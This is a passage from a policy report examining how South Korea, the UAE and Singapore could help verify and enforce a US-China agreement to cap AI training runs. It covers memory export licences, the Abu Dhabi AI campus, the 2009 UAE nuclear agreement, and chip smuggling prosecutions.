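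A narrow exception lets companies from the United States and certain allies, including South Korea, send slower types of HBM to packaging sites in China. The company that designed the finished chip must buy the memory directly, and the memory must go straight to the packaging site. If the site does not belong to an American or allied company, it must return the finished chips to the memory exporter, which compares the number of stacks in them with the number it sent. If the counts differ by more than 1 per cent, the exporter must resolve the difference before shipping more, and must report it to the US government if it cannot.

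A slowdown agreement could use the same method on a larger scale. Many leading AI processors carry eight stacks each. If TSMC reported making a million such processors and the memory companies had sold nine million stacks, inspectors would have to account for the extra million, enough for 125,000 more processors. Some would be spare stock or manufacturing waste. But a company hiding processors from inspectors in Taiwan would also have to hide its memory purchases in South Korea.

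### Licences for Korean factories in China

Samsung makes flash memory, which stores data when the power is off, in Xi'an. SK Hynix makes flash memory in Dalian and working memory in Wuxi. These factories need American equipment, so the United States gave both companies a waiver when it restricted exports of chipmaking tools in October 2022. A year later, after working closely with the South Korean government, it made the waiver open-ended by listing the factories as "validated end-users", according to Export Compliance Daily (2025).

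The Trump administration called these waivers a loophole. In *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (August 2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security said it would license what the companies needed to run their existing factories but did not intend to let them expand capacity or upgrade technology. The waivers ended on 31 December 2025. The Bureau estimated in *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) that the change would produce 1,000 more licence applications a year. China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, objected that Washington had turned export controls into a tool.

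Just before the deadline, American officials replaced the waivers with one licence per company for all of 2026 (The Standard, *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*). The licences limit quantities, and the companies must apply again for 2027. Samsung and SK Hynix have responded by spending more on equipment for their Chinese flash factories while they can still get it (Wang 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*).

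The limits on expansion helped end a plan to build two flash memory plants in New York State. SK Hynix's American subsidiary, Solidigm, planned to invest about $45 billion in the plants and wanted to pay for them partly by producing more in Dalian. Its executives met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times between August and early November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler would not agree to more American tools for expansion in China, and Solidigm dropped the plan on 4 December. A weaker flash memory market also contributed, according to a source in Reuters' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026).

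A November 2026 rule created a separate problem for Samsung's foundry business by narrowing a fast track that let foundries rely on approved packaging companies when filling orders from designers in third countries. American officials wanted to stop Chinese buyers from using shell companies, but South Korean foundries and packagers fear losing business, according to 이 (2026) in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*.

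Annual licences give Washington strong leverage over Samsung and SK Hynix, because it can reconsider their access every year. For instance, it could require full reports of their HBM sales as a condition of the next licence. China has leverage over the same factories because they are on its territory. *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (Lee, 2026) describes how Chinese state media have used the Solidigm dispute to urge South Korean companies to resist American pressure. Under a joint agreement, the two great powers could press Samsung and SK Hynix in the same direction.

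### What Seoul has won in return

South Korea made its largest gains in a broader deal with the United States, which the two governments set out in a joint fact sheet in November 2025. South Korea promised to invest $350 billion there, including $150 billion for shipbuilding. The United States set its general tariff on South Korean goods at 15 per cent and said it intended to give South Korean chips terms no worse than those it offered any comparable exporter, which in practice meant Taiwan.

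Washington also approved South Korean plans for nuclear-powered attack submarines. It said it would support a process leading to civilian uranium enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, nearly fifty years after it made Seoul cancel the French plant. These concessions matter more to South Korea's security than a tool licence, but the country needs further agreements and years of work before it can use them.

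The trade terms have been less secure. On 3 December 2026 the US Trade Representative published a finding that South Korean industrial policy unfairly burdened American commerce, citing the country's large share of the memory market. The office proposed considering duties of up to 25 per cent, subject to exemptions and existing commitments. Lee (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* that Trump also threatened much higher tariffs on companies that do not build factories in the United States. SK Hynix is building a $4 billion HBM packaging plant in Indiana, but it does not expect mass production there until the second half of 2029.

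American AI companies need high-bandwidth memory, so the chance of punishment, p, is low, and the gain from unrestricted sales, G, is very large. SK Hynix's revenue passed 100 trillion won ($75 billion) between July and September, with an operating margin of 80 per cent, according to Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*. That is an operating profit of about $60 billion. The company also has long-term agreements with 14 major customers. Like TSMC, it would lose far more from a cap on the world's AI computing power than from a limit on only the largest training runs, and a cap could also cause disputes over those agreements.

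### South Korea's own models

South Korea's government wants the country to become one of the world's three leading AI powers. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage and NC AI, to build models that would perform at least 95 per cent as well as the world's best. It offered them computing power, data and help with hiring, and planned to eliminate teams in regular reviews. In January 2026 it dropped Naver and NC AI. Naver had broken the programme's rules on independence by using part of a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

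LG's K-EXAONE was the strongest of the first group. That month it ranked seventh among open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, in an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It was the only model in the top ten from outside the United States and China. The ranking left out the closed American models, most of which were stronger. At the end of 2026 South Korea still had no model at the frontier.

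South Korea also has less computing power than its role in making AI hardware would suggest. In June 2026, it had no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). The paper estimates that a data centre there takes 40 months from approval to running its first chips, compared with 24 in the United States, partly because electricity grid upgrades often run late.

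Nvidia promised in October 2025 to supply more than 260,000 processors to the South Korean government and four companies: Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver. That is about two and a half times the number OpenAI was running at one site in Texas two months later. The purchases will help South Korean laboratories, but they also increase A, because Nvidia needs American permission to sell its best processors abroad. South Korea depends on American processor designs even when the processors use South Korean memory.

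South Korea already has a law that an agreement could build on, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP (arithmetic operations) must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and prepare for safety incidents. The law also requires labels on AI-generated content and extra care in fields such as health care and lending.

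The Act doesn't limit how large a training run may be. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $23,000, and the government promised at least a year without fines. Systems used only for defence or national security are exempt. South Korea's state-backed models of early 2026 were far below the threshold. The law would mainly help a slowdown by giving officials a reason to ask developers how much computing power they have used. To enforce a slowdown, parliament would have to add a limit on training runs and much larger penalties.

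South Korean leaders have generally favoured AI rules that include both great powers. In May 2024 South Korea and Britain hosted a summit in Seoul where 16 companies, including Samsung, Naver and China's Zhipu AI, promised not to develop or deploy models whose severe risks they could not sufficiently reduce. When Asia-Pacific leaders adopted a voluntary AI initiative in Gyeongju in November 2025, President Lee Jae-myung's office presented it as the first AI text at that level to include both the United States and China.

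Tran (2026) argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that when Washington and Beijing cannot verify each other's claims about AI, states with technical ability and ties to both can gain influence by offering trusted testing and certification. South Korea has the expertise, but Beijing might doubt its neutrality because it hosts American troops and depends on annual American licences.

### The missile guidelines

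South Korea tested its first ballistic missile, the Baekgom, in September 1978. The missile was based on an American air-defence missile and could reach Pyongyang. American officials feared an arms race between the two Koreas, and they had recently stopped a South Korean programme that might have supplied a nuclear warhead. In 1979 South Korea's defence minister agreed, in a letter to the American commander in the country, to limit ballistic missiles to a range of 180 kilometres and a payload of 500 kilograms. In return, South Korea could continue to get American missile technology.

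The arrangement was not a treaty, so the two governments could change it without a vote in either legislature. They relaxed it four times before ending it.

| Year | What changed | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Range rose to 300 km, with a 500 kg payload | North Korea had fired a rocket over Japan in 1998, and South Korea was joining an international group that controls missile exports |
| 2012 | Range rose to 800 km with 500 kg; shorter-range missiles could carry more | A South Korean warship had sunk and North Korea had shelled an island in 2010; North Korea was also testing longer-range rockets |
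| 2017 | The payload limit ended, but the 800 km range limit remained | North Korea had carried out its sixth nuclear test, and Seoul wanted warheads that could destroy deep bunkers |
| 2020 | South Korea could use solid fuel in space rockets | Seoul wanted a cheaper way to launch satellites, including military ones |
| 2021 | All the guidelines ended | North Korea's missiles could reach the United States, Seoul wanted full control of its own programme, and Washington wanted a stronger ally |

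The original limit lasted about 22 years, but the later versions lasted roughly eleven, five, three and one. Most of the changes followed North Korean advances. The guidelines bound only South Korea, so the United States could not offer it North Korean restraint in return for its own. Each North Korean test raised G, the gain to South Korea from longer-range missiles, and made the cap harder for the United States to defend.

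South Korea also developed weapons that the cap did not cover. The 2001 version put no range limit on cruise missiles with payloads of up to 500 kilograms, and South Korea built some that could fly more than 1,000 kilometres. By then its engineers needed less American help, so A had fallen too. A cap on the size of AI training runs could similarly lead laboratories to work on more efficient methods or improve models after the main training run.

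The cap was still useful to Washington. South Korea kept negotiating changes to the missile guidelines instead of renouncing them, and the limits delayed its longer-range ballistic missiles by decades. An AI cap would probably come under pressure much sooner, since a rival's model can improve substantially within months. How long South Korea accepted it would depend heavily on China. A US-led club that restrained South Korean laboratories but not Chinese ones would repeat the main weakness of the missile guidelines. An agreement that verifiably limited both great powers would give Seoul less reason to ask for a higher cap.

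## The United Arab Emirates and large data centres

Processors and memory from Taiwan and South Korea go into data centres, and the UAE is building one of the largest complexes outside the two great powers. It has the electricity, land and money, but needs American permission for the chips. A slowdown agreement would have to cover hosts like the UAE, because a developer that could not legally train a model at home might try to train it there. The UAE has accepted a strict limit on a dangerous technology before. In 2009, in return for American nuclear cooperation, it promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel.

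### The campus in Abu Dhabi

Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled the UAE-US AI Campus in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) puts the campus's planned capacity at 5 gigawatts, more than any other AI campus outside the United States. The UAE's four nuclear reactors together produce only slightly more power than that.

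The developer is G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the president's brother and the UAE's national security adviser. G42 is paying for the buildings of the first phase, Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle will operate, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* (2025). This phase will use 1 gigawatt and cost about $30 billion.

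Little of the campus exists so far. In December 2026, Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* that two buildings were complete for the first 200 megawatts, or 4 per cent of the planned total. According to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, the buildings were then entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and computers before regular service begins.

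G42 has American approval for far fewer chips than the full campus would need. In November 2025 the Commerce Department cleared it to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors. A gigawatt of data centre capacity takes roughly 500,000 chips, according to the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), so 35,000 would use about 70 megawatts. The UAE's ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced in a May 2026 speech that the first batch had arrived (the UAE Embassy's *Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo* (2026)). G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Emirati newspaper Aletihad that the company also had licences for chips from AMD and Cerebras.

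The UAE also trains its own models and wants to export them to countries that Western products serve poorly, according to the South China Morning Post. A state research institute released the first Falcon models in 2023, and one of them briefly led a public ranking of open-weight models. In 2025, an Abu Dhabi university and G42 released K2 Think, which builds on a model from China's Alibaba. At the end of 2026, the strongest models were American and the best open-weight models were Chinese. The UAE therefore matters to a slowdown mainly as a host for other countries' developers.

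### What the war with Iran changed

The United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and showed its supposed location on a map. The site is near an air base that houses American troops.

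The original plan put the whole campus on 26 square kilometres. People familiar with the project told Reuters the UAE would now probably keep the first phase where it is and spread the rest across the country. Officials were considering air defences, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the project's details to meet security and resilience standards.

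A scattered network would be harder to inspect than a single campus, especially if some of it were inside mountains. But dispersal might also make a forbidden training run less attractive, because very large runs are harder to do across several sites than on processors that sit close together with fast connections between them.

The attacks made the UAE more dependent on American air defence and also gave Washington a reason to reward it. The UAE's help in the war led to better access to chips within months.

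### How access became conditional

G42 used to buy servers and other data centre equipment from Huawei. American officials worried that Chinese companies could use or learn from American technology installed beside this equipment. In October 2023 the United States began requiring licences for advanced AI chips bound for the UAE. That December Xiao said that G42 would phase out purchases of Huawei hardware (Fortune, 2023).

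Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 and took a seat on its board. The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement after close consultation with the US and UAE governments. The agreement sets binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. Microsoft also took on part of the work of a government inspector, because it gained the right to audit how G42 used the technology, as TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* describes.

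In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which put countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies, including Taiwan and South Korea, could buy AI chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. The UAE, Singapore, Israel and most other countries were in the middle tier.

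Each middle-tier country had a quota through 2027 equal to about 50,000 of the leading processors of the time. A government could double its quota by signing an agreement with Washington on security and export controls. Companies that passed a security review could buy more, but an American cloud company could put no more than 7 per cent of its AI computing power in any one of these countries. The quotas would have limited how much compute a country could accumulate, even if it signed no treaty.

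Companies were supposed to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. Combs (2026), in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*, reports that Microsoft and Nvidia had lobbied against the Biden administration's restrictions, arguing that they would push allies to buy Chinese chips. The law firm Covington (2026) noted that the Commerce Department had not formally repealed the rule by July 2026. The department relied on part of the rule's text to keep licence requirements for the UAE.

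Trump arrived in Abu Dhabi the same week as the announcement. The UAE agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for advanced chips. SemiAnalysis reported an import quota of 500,000 top Nvidia chips a year, of which 100,000 would go to G42 and the rest to American companies. G42's yearly share would be twice what the earlier rule had allowed the whole country over three years without special approval.

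The chips came more slowly than the announcement suggested. The first approvals, in October 2025, went only to American companies such as Oracle, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. G42 was approved in November, subject to "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Pietsch (2025), *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*. The Middle East Institute urged the Commerce Department to publish these requirements so that other countries and companies would know what to expect.

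In July 2026 the United States moved the UAE into a group of trusted countries that includes the NATO members. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* connects the decision to Emirati military help. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the UAE is the only country in the group outside the multilateral export-control regimes. Israel, which fought alongside the United States, is not in the group.

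G42 and its subsidiary Core42 can now buy AI chips without a licence, but only until 6 April 2027. To keep this status after that, they must become American companies or apply again, and the Commerce Department can refuse. According to TNW, Bloomberg reported in September that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. G42 declined to comment.

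### Who owns, uses and inspects the chips

G42 owns the chips it buys for its own clusters, and American companies can bring in others under their own approvals. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) lists the approved buyers: G42, Core42, Emirati government agencies but not state-owned corporations, and eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI). A shipment needs a licence unless the recipient and all the end users are approved.

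These rules are meant mainly to keep China out. Chips for a company headquartered in China still need a licence, wherever it operates. The rules were looser for Chinese customers who rented computing power. Covington explains that supplying chips to train a model for a Chinese company could require a licence if the supplier had reason to know the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Training an ordinary commercial model for a Chinese company did not meet that condition. The Commerce Department moved to restrict such rentals in November.

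The July rule does not limit the size of a training run. Once the Abu Dhabi campus was large enough, OpenAI could train its most capable model there without breaking the rule. A slowdown agreement would therefore have to add a limit on the size of training runs, because the current system checks only who has the chips and who uses them.

The Commerce Department keeps an export control officer in the UAE, who works with Emirati authorities to watch for diversion. G42 runs its American chips in what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, with screened staff, restricted access and continuous logging. In February 2026 G42 announced a plan to verify each chip's location and to track its use with cryptography, so that American officials could see whether anyone unauthorised had access. Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, told Congress that the plan was voluntary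 and could be a model for others.

The embassy's website describes this monitoring as a pilot already under way, but G42's announcement calls it an intention. In April, the State Department said the company and its American partners were still "exploring" it, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). No agreement should depend on the system until outsiders have tested it.

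If G42 broke its promises, the Commerce Department could withdraw its approval or let it expire, and could prosecute violations of export law. The July rule has no special penalty for a host and no procedure for recovering chips. Washington could stop new deliveries, but the processors already in Abu Dhabi would stay there.

### The nuclear agreement of 2009

Dubai was once a base for the largest known nuclear smuggling network. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work, sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Enrichment uses centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at very high speed to concentrate the type of uranium needed for reactor fuel or bombs. Khan's associate B. S. A. Tahir managed much of the trade through a computer company in Dubai, where goods could arrive from one country and leave for another with new paperwork. In October 2003 Western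 governments diverted a ship, the *BBC China*, carrying centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya. Two months later Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme.

The UAE had no comprehensive export-control law at the time. In early 2007 the US Commerce Department proposed stricter licensing for countries through which sensitive goods were often diverted, and the UAE was an obvious candidate. The UAE passed an export-control law later that year. It also wanted nuclear power, so it needed to convince Washington that it could be trusted with reactors even though the Khan network had operated there.

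American law requires a formal agreement before significant nuclear trade can begin. In its 2009 agreement with the United States, the UAE promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory, and it banned both in its own law. It also accepted broader IAEA inspections. If it broke the promise, the United States could end cooperation and demand the return of nuclear material and equipment. American officials began to call these terms the "gold standard". A South Korean company then led construction of the UAE's four reactors, which now supply about a quarter of the country's electricity.

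The UAE gave up little by making the promise. It had no enrichment or reprocessing plant to close, and it could buy fuel from several countries. In the condition A + pS > G, A was large because the UAE gained access to reactors, and G was small because enriching its own fuel would have been expensive and would have saved very little money.

The UAE was more concerned about its neighbours getting better terms. The agreement came with a written assurance that the UAE's terms would be no less favourable than those of any other Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons. If another state got better terms, the UAE could ask to renegotiate. In 2015 the United States and other powers made a deal that let Iran continue limited enrichment. Ed Royce, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Otaiba had told him that the UAE no longer felt bound by its promise, but the UAE kept it.

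Few countries followed the UAE's example. Taiwan accepted a similar ban when it renewed its agreement in 2014. Jordan refused, and Saudi Arabia resisted the same terms for years. Vietnam's 2014 agreement has no binding ban. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows peaceful enrichment, so these governments saw the American terms as a demand to surrender a right, and they could also ask Russia, China or France for reactors. The states that accepted were either very dependent on Washington or had little use for what they gave up.

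### A similar exchange for AI training

The UAE's embassy presents the AI partnership as a continuation of this nuclear record. In a comparable exchange, the UAE would ban training runs above a certain size on its territory. In return, it would get a steady supply of chips for running existing models and assured access to the best of them. That access would correspond to the imported fuel its reactors use.

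The UAE might accept a ban on the largest training runs. Otaiba said in May that American technology in Abu Dhabi could serve about half the world's population, which describes a business that runs models for customers more than it trains them. A ban would leave most of that business intact. The UAE would lose more if developers had planned to train their next frontier models there. The ban would also end any Emirati hope of building a frontier model.

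Checking such a ban would be harder than checking the nuclear one, because an enrichment plant is a distinct facility that a country can choose not to build, whereas the same processors can be used to answer customers' questions one day and train a model the next. A larger cluster could pass a treaty limit sooner, so inspectors would need to know both how many chips it had and what they were being used for. G42's planned tracking system could help if it also added up the computing power each customer used for a single job.

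China would also object, because the planned monitoring would give information about activity in Abu Dhabi only to American officials. If the two powers agreed to cap training, China would want assurance that OpenAI or Google was not exceeding the cap in the Gulf. An inspectorate that reported to both powers could provide this, as the IAEA did for the nuclear agreement. The UAE would then be letting an outside body inspect the work of American companies in its data centres, and those companies would probably object more than the UAE would.

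Other states refused the nuclear terms that the UAE accepted, which suggests that the UAE would not forgo large training runs for long if other states did not do the same. The Commerce Department approved 35,000 chips each for G42 and the Saudi company Humain on the same day. If Humain could train frontier models and G42 could not, the UAE would want to be released from its promise. An AI agreement would therefore need to set the same limit throughout the region, or at least give the UAE the kind of assurance it obtained in 2009. The United States is in a better position to ask for this than it was with reactors, because no other country can yet supply comparable processors in quantity.

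### Which side depends on the other

Supporters of the present deals argue that American chips give Washington leverage over the UAE. The Middle East Institute expects the arrangement to keep the Gulf "anchored to the American technology stack", and Otaiba told his audience in May, "We are not hedging." G42's conduct supports the argument. To keep buying chips, it has given up Huawei, accepted a Microsoft director and auditor, and offered to let American officials monitor its clusters, and it is now reportedly considering an American majority owner. Each approval has been temporary or conditional, so Washington has been able to ask for more each time.

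The opposite argument is that the UAE gains leverage over Washington as the campus grows. At 500,000 processors per gigawatt, the complete campus would contain about 2.5 million. American companies would own or operate many of them and would have promised their capacity to customers. If Washington cut off the UAE, it would also hurt those companies, much as cutting off Taiwan would hurt Nvidia. The Emirati government would also control the campus's land and electricity in a serious dispute.

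Money also gives the UAE influence. It has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Shortly before Trump's inauguration, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan report, lists at least ten later policy decisions that benefited the UAE. Helberg rejected any connection, saying that the United States wants to export AI chips anyway, and no authority has found wrongdoing. Even without improper influence, a president who wants Emirati investment and military help has reasons to overlook a violation. That lowers p, the chance that the UAE would be caught and punished.

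The weaker part of this argument is that the UAE could turn to China for chips. Huawei supplied G42 before and would presumably like to again, and American companies often warn that customers who cannot buy from them will go to China. But by the estimates Feith cited, Huawei's output is tiny compared with American production, and Chinese developers want those chips themselves. Huawei could supply enough to run models for Emirati users, but not enough to fill a campus of several gigawatts. If China were a party to the slowdown agreement, it would also have promised not to supply a forbidden project.

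For now Washington has the stronger position. The campus was not yet in regular service in December 2026, and G42's right to buy chips without a licence runs out in April 2027. Washington could most easily obtain a limit on training by making it a condition of the next approval, before American companies depend on the site. The reported sale of G42 would put its owners under American law and give Washington another way to enforce the limit, but it would also remove the deadline that has made G42 willing to accept new conditions.

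## Singapore as a trading hub and a neutral convener

Singapore matters to a slowdown agreement because companies there order, pay for and forward AI hardware used in other countries. Its own factories make simpler chips for appliances, cars and industrial machines. Many of the processors that companies buy through Singapore never go there, whereas the UAE's imported processors are meant for a few known sites. Inspectors trying to follow each processor from TSMC's factories to a data centre would need records from the companies in Singapore. Singapore also has working relations with both great powers, and in 2025 it brought American and Chinese researchers together to agree on priorities for AI safety research.

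### Chips billed to Singapore and chips delivered there

Nvidia attributed 22 per cent of its revenue, about $7.7 billion, to Singapore in the quarter that ended in October 2024, more than to any country except the United States. In February 2025 Tan See Leng, then second minister for trade and industry, told parliament that products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, which would be under $351 million. According to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng* (2025), the larger figure shows where customers were billed. International companies often buy through one regional office and have the goods sent elsewhere.

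Nvidia's figure for the whole financial year was slightly higher, with shipments to customers based in Singapore producing about 2 per cent of its revenue (Fortune, 2025). By either figure, most of the hardware went to other countries.

Ordering servers through Singapore and shipping them elsewhere is not suspicious in itself. An American cloud company might place an order through its Singapore office, have the servers assembled in Taiwan and install them in Malaysia. Singapore then has the invoice, Taiwan the export record and Malaysia the import record. A smuggler's paperwork can look identical until the servers leave Malaysia, so an inspector would have to combine all three records and then visit the data centre.

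Nvidia's public accounts now show less of this trade. In the third quarter of its 2026 financial year, it began reporting revenue by the location of its direct customers' headquarters, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). This means an American company's purchases through Singapore count as American revenue, so newer figures cannot be compared with the 22 per cent.

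### The servers sent to Malaysia

Singapore's police began investigating several companies in February 2025 after an anonymous tip about servers exported to Malaysia. That month prosecutors charged three men with fraud. The servers in the case were worth more than $390 million, according to Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips*.

The main defendants ran the Aperia Group, a set of Singaporean technology companies. Prosecutors allege that between November 2023 and February 2025 the defendants told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the servers' end user. By July 2026 prosecutors had charged four people and four companies. Police had also seized about S$1 million ($800,000) and blocked the sale of a house worth about S$55 million ($43 million), Chua (2026) reported in *Nvidia chips case*. Aperia's former chief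 executive faces 11 charges and allegedly used more than S$38 million of criminal proceeds to buy the house. His lawyers said he and the companies would contest every charge, Alkhatib (2026) reported in *Nvidia chips case*.

In November prosecutors charged a fifth person, an officer of two companies that had acquired 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions. He faces one money-laundering charge for each transaction, each carrying up to ten years in prison, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). If each server held eight processors, a common number, the total was about 7,300. No court has reached a verdict, and prosecutors have not shown publicly where the servers ended up.

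### Two investigations of Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud computing company incorporated in Singapore, was an Nvidia customer. The US Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 for possible export violations. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to it, and American agents inspected the company with Singaporean police, according to a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026).

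Singapore had been investigating Megaspeed separately since February 2025 but learned of the American interest only on the day of the inspection. The police were trying to find out whether servers sent through Singapore to Malaysia had gone on to another country, contrary to what companies had declared, but could not tell from Singaporean records alone. They asked Supermicro for information, received little, and from July 2025 repeatedly asked American officials to help. In November 2026 they were still waiting for most of what they wanted, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026).

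The police concluded in February 2026 that they had too little evidence to charge Megaspeed's former chief executive over the declarations. They warned her for giving them inaccurate information about her role and barred her from returning to Singapore. They are still investigating the company and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

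On 8 December, American prosecutors charged a Chinese executive with conspiring to send Nvidia servers to China for Megaspeed and other customers, in what they called a "multibillion-dollar conspiracy". His alleged partners include a co-founder of an American server manufacturer. The co-founder, first charged in March, is awaiting trial, and the other two defendants are fugitives, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Scribner (2026) reported in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* that the alleged customers include a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military.

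The United States may have withheld information from Singapore to protect its own criminal case, although neither government has said so. The two governments are friendly, yet they investigated the same company for months without combining their evidence. Gaps like this lower p, the chance of punishment. A slowdown agreement would have to require governments to exchange shipping records routinely, before anyone suspects a crime.

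### Which controls Singapore enforces

Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act of 2002 regulates the export, transit and brokering of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses. Its control list follows the Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded CoCom, and three other international arrangements that cover nuclear supplies, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons. Singapore also carries out UN Security Council sanctions.

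Singapore does not enforce another country's unilateral export controls, such as the American rules on AI chips. The foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told parliament that some 200 countries could each issue such rules and that Singapore had no legal duty to enforce them all. But the government expects companies to take account of foreign rules that apply to them, and it prosecutes companies that use fraud to evade those rules. Balakrishnan said that Singapore's reputation as an honest place to do business was at stake. Singapore also needs American processors for its own data centres.

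The Aperia defendants are therefore on trial for allegedly lying to suppliers, not for sending AI chips to China. Taiwan's prosecutors similarly had to base their first smuggling arrests on the use of false documents. This approach works only if someone lied, and it would be harder to prove that a supplier was deceived if its own managers knew where the servers were going, as American prosecutors allege in the Megaspeed case.

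Since 2025 Singapore has changed its guidance and enforcement more than its law. In April and June of that year, the trade ministry and customs service sent companies advisories about foreign controls on advanced chips and AI, and about declaring exports accurately. That October the government introduced a grant that companies can use for trade compliance, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on support measures for Singapore-based firms* (2026). In November 2026 the home affairs ministry repeated that Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral controls.

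A slowdown agreement between Washington and Beijing alone would create a similar difficulty, because Singapore would have had no part in making it. Singapore would probably find it much easier to accept a Security Council resolution or an agreement that other states could join. Balakrishnan told parliament that small states have to support international law and multilateral institutions. Singapore would also give up little by joining, since it has no frontier laboratory and its government earns little from smuggling. It could then add AI servers to its control list. The law's rules on brokering might also let it regulate sales that its companies arrange when the goods never enter the country.

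### How many chips smugglers move

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled AI chips. The best-known estimate comes from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which concluded in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the researchers relied largely on press reports and on assumptions about how much smuggling those reports had missed.

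Financial Times reporters used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to trace at least $1 billion of Nvidia processors that reached China in three months of 2025. Sellers were asking about $490,000 for a server with eight B200 processors. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 16,000 processors, or 65,000 a year if the trade continued at the same rate. This evidence is more direct than the think tank's, but it covers only the deals the reporters could find.

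Criminal cases are a third, incomplete measure. The Commerce and Justice Departments said in November 2026 that American prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations involving billions of dollars' worth of chips. If an older server with eight processors costs $300,000, each billion dollars represents about 27,000 processors. The charges are allegations covering several years, and some of the shipments may have failed. The number of cases also depends on what investigators notice, so a rise may reflect better policing.

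| Source | What it covers | Approximate number of processors | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think tank estimate | Smuggling into China in 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand; median 140,000 | Depends on assumptions about unreported cases |
| Financial Times investigation | Three months of 2025 | 16,000, converted from $1 billion | Includes only deals that reporters traced |
| Aperia case | Servers bought in 2023–2025 | 10,000, converted from $390 million | Final destination unproven |

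If most of the Aperia servers reached China, the think tank's lowest figure is probably too low, because one group of companies would account for much of it. The median is more than a quarter of SemiAnalysis's estimate of the number of Ascend processors Huawei shipped in 2024. None of these figures includes the TSMC dies that Huawei obtained through Sophgo.

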